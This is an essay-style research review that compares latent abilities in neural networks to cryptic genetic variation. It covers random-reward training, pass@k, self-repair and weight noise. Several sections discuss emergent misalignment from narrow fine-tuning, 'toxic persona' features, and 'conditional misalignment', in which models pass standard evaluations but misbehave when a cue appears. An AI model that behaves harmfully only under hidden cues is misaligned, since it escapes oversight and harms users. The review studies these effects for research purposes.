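Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model's gain must come from something it could already do. This makes the experiment unusually good at separating release from new learning. But random and wrong rewards mostly failed to help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

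Random rewards can have a consistent effect because of clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20 percent in either direction. When rewards are random, the only push left on average comes from clipping, which raises a probability that has fallen below the lower limit and reduces one that has risen above the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random changes seldom take it past either. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Training then makes the model's most likely choices even more likely, whether or not they are right.

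Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code while working out 65 percent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9 percent were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, nearly half the total gain.

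Shao and colleagues confirmed the importance of code without training the model. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence stating that it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, but the same sentence reduced the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. In training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved when they rewarded only correctly formatted answers without code. It still improved when they rewarded particular wrong answers without code, so code can't be the whole explanation. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with correct rewards, where training made the most successful ways of reasoning more common while the success rate of each stayed about the same.

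#### Were the answers in the training data?

Wu and colleagues propose that the random rewards helped Qwen to recall answers it had memorized. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2 percent correctly.

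They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

The evidence of memorization is strong, so MATH-500 scores overstate how well Qwen can reason. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive about why random rewards worked. Wu and colleagues themselves say that clipping favours tokens that already have a high probability, and that the model was much less certain about long calculations. Random rewards might therefore fail on those calculations even if they can strengthen a useful method on other problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewards of this kind also helped a Llama model on two tasks, although the model almost never wrote code.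 *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) re-examined random rewards using training data not listed among Qwen's sources, and concluded that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network, but it classed a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes much of what the study needed to show, because a model could also start getting a question right by switching to a better method.

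In either case, the rewards released something the model had acquired in pretraining. The disagreement is over whether that was a useful method or memorized answers. Shao and colleagues revised their summary in February 2026 to acknowledge that gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

A clumsy prompt can also make a model's score before training understate its ability. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly reduced Qwen's score before training, and that much of the apparent gain only brought it back to the level it reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. In one such comparison, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that much of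 the gain came from learning the format, but some exceeded what format rewards or worked examples could achieve.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Correct rewards do contain information, so they could teach a model something new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

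$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80 percent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 5 to 40 percent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

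Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so the team read the model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had solved 25 problems, and for 24 of these at least one attempt had used valid reasoning.

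The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes existing reasoning more likely but doesn't add new kinds. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend what the model could solve. The comparison is good evidence that many apparently new abilities were already within the original model's reach. The training may still have taught something, because a model could learn a new method while becoming less varied in its attempts, which would reduce its pass@k. The study covered open models and training methods available in early 2025, and the researchers expected that more training and better exploration might give different results.

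The strongest objections concern tasks with several steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem in about 1 attempt in 1,000. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model will solve it in about 35 percent of attempts. One could say that the training only improved ten existing skills, or that it produced an ability the model had practically lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that practice on solvable steps lets a model construct solutions that were absent before.

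Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A solution's structure depends on which operations it does first. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers, and with different structures, than they had seen in training. They learned solutions that divide the work evenly earlier than those that need a long chain of steps. Pass@k doesn't show any of this, because it only measures whether an answer was right.

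Later experiments controlled what the model had learned beforehand, which makes it easier to tell the release of existing abilities from new learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part depends on the previous answer. When the earlier training included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five. When it included only single problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. In this experiment, reinforcement learning therefore improved the ability to combine skills only when the model already had some of that ability.

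*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on separate skills with the same training on tasks that combine them, and found that practising the skills separately wasn't enough. In earlier work, models did learn to combine skills they had only learned separately, so the outcome may depend on the task. There is also a theoretical reason to expect separate practice to fall short, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many settings, these methods succeed only if the original model already covers good answers well.

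Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that most of the internal features that training strengthened were already present, but that 13 seemed to appear during training. These 13 features suggest new learning but don't prove it, because a feature that was initially too weak to detect would also look new.

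### Narrow training that changes broad dispositions

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models on insecure code led to harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but stronger on some questions than on others.

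Insecure code contains no instructions for behaving badly in conversation, so training on it seems to have released a disposition that the model already had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation based on personas, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad answers in one subject may make the model more likely to write like a malicious person in general.

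The study found patterns of internal activity, called features, that correspond to such personas. Strengthening one "toxic persona" feature made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment. Misalignment also emerged in models that had received no safety training, which counts against the simplest masking explanation, that narrow fine-tuning only removes safety training and so exposes behaviour the training had hidden.

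Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62 percent of cases in models that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning. Like the sentence about Python, this intervention changes behaviour without training, so the models must already have been able to produce such answers. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

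However, a model that can produce harmful answers isn't necessarily disposed to give them, and a strong enough push might cause bad behaviour by a different route from fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues also found the features by comparing models before and after misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids that comparison by identifying the relevant internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then tests whether they are involved in the later misalignment, using random directions as a control. This is more direct evidence that the fine-tuning uses something already in the model. As another sign of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

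Fine-tuning might also weaken a model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than just making it favour a worse one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers this possibility and proposes combining harmful fine-tuning with extra training that preserves how the model answers questionnaires as each character. If the misalignment still appeared, a shift from one intact character to another would be enough to explain it.

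The evidence for release is fairly strong here, but it lacks the control that made the experiment on plot twists informative. To add that control, researchers would need to pretrain a model on text with few malicious characters, then give it the same narrow fine-tuning. If it became just as misaligned, stored personas could not be the main cause.

### Canalization in evolved image networks

*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) applies the biological term "canalization" to neural networks. It examines images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. A small neural network produces each picture by calculating the colour of each point from its position. The program randomly changes the connections of the chosen networks to make the next generation,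 so these networks evolve and are not trained.

The team varied one connection at a time and watched how the picture changed. In a picture of an object in a spotlight, some connections changed only the object's size, some only its shadow, and some only the spotlight. Others made the object and its shadow grow together. But in a picture of a dolphin, most connections changed the eye, the snout and the water at once.

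Huizinga and colleagues call the first pattern canalization because mutations tend to change the picture in some ways and not in others. They compare it to human legs, which vary in length from person to person, though one person's two legs rarely differ much. Waddington used the term differently. The networks channel variation into particular forms, but the study doesn't show that they store differences that have no visible effect until conditions change, so it isn't evidence about whether training releases hidden abilities.

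The Picbreeder study is more relevant to evolvability. The team compared 9,585 Picbreeder networks with networks grown by random mutations alone, and found that the Picbreeder networks were slightly more modular, meaning that their connections formed more distinct groups. Visitors also bred more published descendants from the more modular networks, but the correlation was only 0.026, so modularity accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in the number of descendants. The best evidence comes from the team's detailed analysis of individual pictures by hand, which shows that selection without a fixed goal can produce networks whose mutations change one meaningful part at a time. However, these were mostly the pictures that visitors had used most often, so they may not be typical.

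## How well the biological model fits neural networks

The capacitor model has four parts: a store of hidden differences, a buffer that hides them, a disturbance that releases them, and the claim that they existed before the disturbance. Neural networks have reasonable counterparts for some of these parts, but no study has identified a component that does what Hsp90 is supposed to do. The idea that applies best to networks is that selection can make variation look hidden without any buffer. Few neural network researchers make the comparison with cryptic variation, so most of the matches are inferences from their results.

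### The store: one network or many

Cryptic variation consists of genetic differences among individuals, whereas a latent capability belongs to a single set of weights. Selection has had little chance to act on cryptic variation, but latent capabilities usually develop in training because they help the network predict some of its pretraining text. A closer biological match is a trait that one genotype produces only in certain conditions, such as the carnivorous form of *Spea* tadpoles.

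The better match for cryptic variation is a set of networks that perform equally well but diverge under new conditions, as the 100 copies of BERT did. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, comparing networks bred by visitors to Picbreeder with networks trained to draw exactly the same pictures. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a certain weight smoothly opens the mouth, while changing single weights in the trained network tends to distort the picture incoherently.

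In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested how such networks respond to the same fine-tuning. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why the responses can differ. Two networks both calculate $|x|$, the size of a number without its sign. One uses a single weight for the slope on both sides of zero, and the other uses a separate weight for each side. Training on positive numbers alone then raises the slope for positive numbers from 1 to 1.2 in both networks. Given −10, the first network outputs 12 and the second still outputs 10, although their outputs were identical before this training.

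The team repeatedly trained networks to vary one part of a pattern and then restore it, and checked how well the rest of the pattern survived. The Picbreeder and hand-built networks preserved the rest much better than conventionally trained ones, provided the variation suited their internal organization. Training new networks to copy that organization also reduced the damage, which suggests that the organization matters.

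These differences are cryptic in much the same sense as in biology, because they existed beforehand and a shared disturbance exposed them. But networks don't breed, so a difference between them can spread only if someone copies one network and abandons the others.

### The buffer: self-repair and safety training

A component equivalent to Hsp90 would have to hide existing differences between networks and expose them when it failed. An obvious candidate is self-repair, in which later parts of a language model often make up for some of the loss when researchers remove an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might therefore produce this compensation.

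Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect by replacing the output of individual attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals and amplifies the remaining ones when a large signal disappears.

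Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a response to damage at all. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then weakened the signal from these neurons by degrees. The contribution of a later component to the verdict was roughly

$$E = a + \gamma\lambda$$

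where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3. The component opposes the correct verdict in the intact model, with a contribution of −2, and supports it once the signal is gone, with a contribution of 1. It looks as if it has switched on to repair the damage, but it was a counterweight all along. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 clearly depended on it, 52 as counterweights and 16 in the opposite direction. The proportions partly reflect how the team chose the components.

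Hsp90 hides variants in the course of its routine work, so the comparison doesn't require neural networks to have a special repair mechanism. The greater problem is that these experiments damage one network and measure how well it still performs. That is evidence of robustness, but not that offsetting effects hide differences between networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) comes a little closer, showing that eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, seemed unimportant until the researchers removed the heads they back up. But these were also hidden roles within one network, not hidden differences between networks.

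Safety training can also suppress behaviour that a network's weights still support. Unlike Hsp90, it does this by design and targets particular kinds of behaviour. It is more like selection than like a chaperone, because it acts against behaviour that developers have noticed. A release does not require safety training, since misalignment also emerged in models that had received none.

### The disturbance: noise without a goal

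Unlike an Hsp90 inhibitor, fine-tuning contains information about which outcome the experimenter wants, because the examples or rewards determine how the weights change. It therefore combines the role of the heat shock, which exposes variation, with that of the breeder, who selects for a trait. Training on random rewards is closer to the effect of the drug, and changing the weights at random is closer still.

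Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and measured what share of the altered versions improved at a task. The share rose with model size, and versions that did well at one task often did worse at others. In a separate selection step, they chose the best versions, usually 50 out of several thousand, and combined their answers by vote. For one model with 3 billion weights, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 86.7 percent. Problems that the original model had got wrong accounted for 12.3 percentage points of the gain, and another 19.0 points came from problems it had solved but answered in the wrong format.

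The behaviors that noise reveals depend on earlier training. Gan and Isola pretrained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines and waves. Adding noise then produced versions that continued a particular line well. The same kind of noise had almost no effect on the output of an untrained network. They also suggest that random rewards succeed partly because, on some tasks, most random changes to the weights happen to help.

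The neural thickets hypothesis is that small changes to a large model's weights can produce many networks that are each good at particular tasks. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from selecting altered models and having them vote, but showed that the hypothesis isn't needed to explain them. They left the weights unchanged and gave every token a fixed random bonus or penalty, different in each version of the model. After the same selection and voting, one model's score on MATH-500 rose from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for noise in the weights. Voting among ordinary random samples from the model, with no selection, reached 77.7 percent.

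This weakens the case for hidden specialists but gives more support to release, because the weights never changed and so the model must already have been able to produce most of the correct answers.

Weight noise still differs from an Hsp90 inhibitor, because Gan and Isola gave each version its own random change, as mutation does, whereas the inhibitor does the same thing to every individual and exposes differences they already had. To imitate the inhibitor, researchers would have to apply the same noise to many different networks. Noise can also serve as a control for the disruption fine-tuning causes. According to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that noise reproduces important trends in what models forget after fine-tuning.

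### The origin: released or newly learned

Biologists can separate standing variation from new mutations by reading the founders' DNA. Researchers can read a network's weights just as easily, but the weights are much harder to interpret than DNA.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, proposed a test based on how fine-tuning alters a network's internal signals. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to the weights. For an input $x$, the correction adds

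$$a(x) = \bar{a} + \tilde{a}(x)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all inputs and $\tilde{a}(x)$ is the part specific to $x$. If fine-tuning only selects an ability that the model already has, the same push should work for every input, and the original weights should do the rest. On 17 tasks, the average part alone preserved 85 percent of the improvement. The team also trained a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector per layer. It reached an average accuracy of 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA and 62.0 percent before fine-tuning.

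The control experiment shows that this test can't distinguish releasing an existing ability from learning a new one. It used a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, which the models could learn only from the fine-tuning data. The average part still preserved 74 percent of the improvement, and shift adapters learned these rules as well as LoRA did, so a constant shift can carry new information. On the 17 tasks, removing the average part left 61 percent of the improvement, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on that part.

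Gröger and colleagues have better evidence from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 percent. On science questions, an adapted model did no better than always choosing the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens. The fine-tuning procedure was the same each time, so pretraining must have supplied something the science questions required.

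The team also fine-tuned the model to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 of them, but shift adapters with only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods were about equally good. This suggests that LoRA was teaching the early model something that the later model already had. But a shift adapter's success doesn't rule out that the later model still couldn't write the scripts and was only better prepared to learn them.

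### What filtering by tests leaves behind

The selection argument applies to networks even if they have no buffer. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks, and 20 of them give harmful answers in ordinary tests. Another 20 give harmful answers only when the prompt contains a certain cue, and the first 20 happen to behave well when the cue is present.

| Networks | Harmful without the cue | Harmful with the cue |
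|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20% | 20% |
| The 80 that pass the ordinary tests | 0% | 25% |

Across all 100 networks, the cue makes no difference to the rate of harmful answers. The filter removed only the networks whose harmful behaviour showed, so among the 80 that passed, the cue seems to release suppressed harmful behaviour. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found the same bias in natural yeast strains.

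Developers usually retrain a network instead of discarding it, but similar reasoning applies to dispositions within one network. If training removes only the dispositions that tests reveal, the remaining ones will be those the tests don't trigger.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It tested three ways of preventing or removing emergent misalignment, including diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones and training the model further afterwards. Some of the resulting models showed no misalignment on standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues associated with the harmful examples. The further training matches the filter fairly closely, but diluting the examples does not, because a model trained on a mixture may learn to behave badly only when the cue is present.

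These interventions often made misbehaviour less common even when the cues were present, whereas a perfect filter would have left it just as common. Dispositions in one network share weights, so training against a visible one can weaken a hidden one. Masel makes a similar point about leaky hidden variants, the worst of which selection can remove while they are still mostly hidden. How much tests miss therefore depends on how closely the hidden dispositions are tied to the visible ones.

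### Flat regions and robust gene networks

Simulated gene networks became robust because the simulation discarded those that never settled. Training a neural network has a comparable side effect. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves the weights down the slope of the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Near a minimum with curvature $c$, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$ at a distance $x$, so the slope is $cx$ and the next step changes the distance to

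$$x' = (1 - \eta c)\,x$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature $c$ is less than $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, every step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other and land further away each time. As *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, gradient descent can converge only to minima that are flat enough. Flatness also limits the damage from small changes to the weights, although no one selected for this robustness.

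Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that lower curvature reduces forgetting in small language models. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $d$, the loss on the original text rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, so halving the curvature should halve the forgetting. Models pretrained with higher peak learning rates forgot less for the same amount of new learning, even when the higher rate made the original model worse.

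Neural networks can differ from the gene networks, which became less sensitive to mutations as they evolved. Curvature often rises during training until it reaches the limit, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Watts and colleagues found that models pretrained in the standard way became more sensitive to fine-tuning as pretraining continued. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make language models less stable during fine-tuning.

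There may also be no general preference for flatness below the limit. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple network trained, as most networks are, on small random batches of data. Training led to the flattest solution only if errors in the training labels were equally large for every output. Otherwise it could favour a very sharp one. Their result assumes a vanishingly small learning rate, at which the limit of $2/\eta$ rules out no solution, so it doesn't contradict that limit.

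The processes differ more fundamentally. The gene networks evolved as a population, whereas gradient descent normally works on one network, without descendants or recombination, and calculates each change from the network's errors. The Picbreeder networks that Huizinga and colleagues studied are closer to biology in this respect because they were bred through crossover as well as mutation.

Flatness is also measured on the loss averaged over all the pretraining data. If a change to the weights raises the loss on one task by 0.1 and lowers it on another by 0.1, the average looks flat even though both tasks are sensitive to the change. Gan and Isola make this point about the specialists they found. This cancellation resembles Hermisson and Wagner's population spread out along a contour, where large underlying differences leave the selected trait unchanged.

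### Rival descriptions

Much of what fine-tuning reveals could have a more ordinary explanation. The network may already have learned a conditional behaviour, such as writing harmful answers in a certain context. Fine-tuning may instead strengthen features that the network already uses for something else. A third possibility is transfer learning, in which pretraining makes a new ability easier to learn without supplying it. The table gives predictions that would help to distinguish these explanations.

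| Description | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Hidden differences behind a buffer | Disabling the buffer makes similar networks diverge in many behaviours, and each network changes in its own repeatable way |
| Conditional behaviour | The right cue is enough, with no change to the weights, and unrelated cues have little effect |
| Reuse of learned features | The features exist before fine-tuning, and blocking them largely prevents the new behaviour |
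| Ordinary transfer learning | The behaviour needs informative examples and grows with their number, while noise and random rewards don't produce it |

More than one description can apply to the same network. Feature reuse best explains the results on emergent misalignment, because the persona features existed before the harmful fine-tuning. The cues in *Conditional misalignment* fit conditional behaviour, and neither result needs a buffer to explain it.

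To test whether fine-tuning reused an existing feature, researchers have to show that the feature controls the new behaviour, then look for it in the original model and test what it did there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method for finding features that differ between a model and its fine-tuned version. In one model, fine-tuned on invented documents about an abortion amendment in Kansas, strengthening a single feature made the model bring up the amendment in response to unrelated prompts. The feature clearly affects the behaviour, but fine-tuning could have created it.

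### Experiments that would decide

Researchers could test the selection argument by fine-tuning 200 copies of one pretrained model, varying only the order of the examples, and measuring some behaviour in each. They would then disturb every copy in the same way, for instance by adding identical noise to the weights, and measure the behaviour again. They would compare the 50 copies that had come closest to the desired behaviour before the disturbance with 50 chosen at random.

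If the disturbance increases the differences only among the filtered copies, filtering is enough to explain the apparent release. If it increases them as much among the random copies, the undisturbed networks were more robust. The researchers would need to choose the copies with one set of questions and measure them with another. Otherwise, some copies would pass by luck, and their scores would spread out again on any new test, even without a disturbance.

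A second version could use training as the filter. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses fine-tuning to target one behaviour, such as expressing a preference for owls, and also measures an untargeted one, such as naming the acacia as a favourite tree. Researchers could use the same design to train against a harmful behaviour that appears in tests, then measure how much of another harmful behaviour, one that needs a cue, survives.

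Another experiment could test where an ability comes from by comparing two models with the same pretraining, except that one never saw text involving the ability, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Both would separately receive ordinary fine-tuning, training with random rewards, and random weight noise, with enough noise to raise the loss on ordinary text as much as fine-tuning does. If noise or random rewards bring out the ability only in the normal model, pretraining had stored it. If only ordinary fine-tuning works, and the normal model just learns faster than the filtered one, transfer learning is the better description.

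The search for a buffer could also use copies of one pretrained model, since a given component probably has a similar role in all of them. Researchers would remove the counterweights involved in self-repair from every copy and measure how far the copies' answers diverge. As a control, they would remove other components that matter equally to ordinary performance. The control is needed because Bergman and Siegal found that deleting almost any gene from their simulated networks exposed variation. A counterweight would therefore count as a special buffer only if removing it exposed clearly more variation than removing the control components did.
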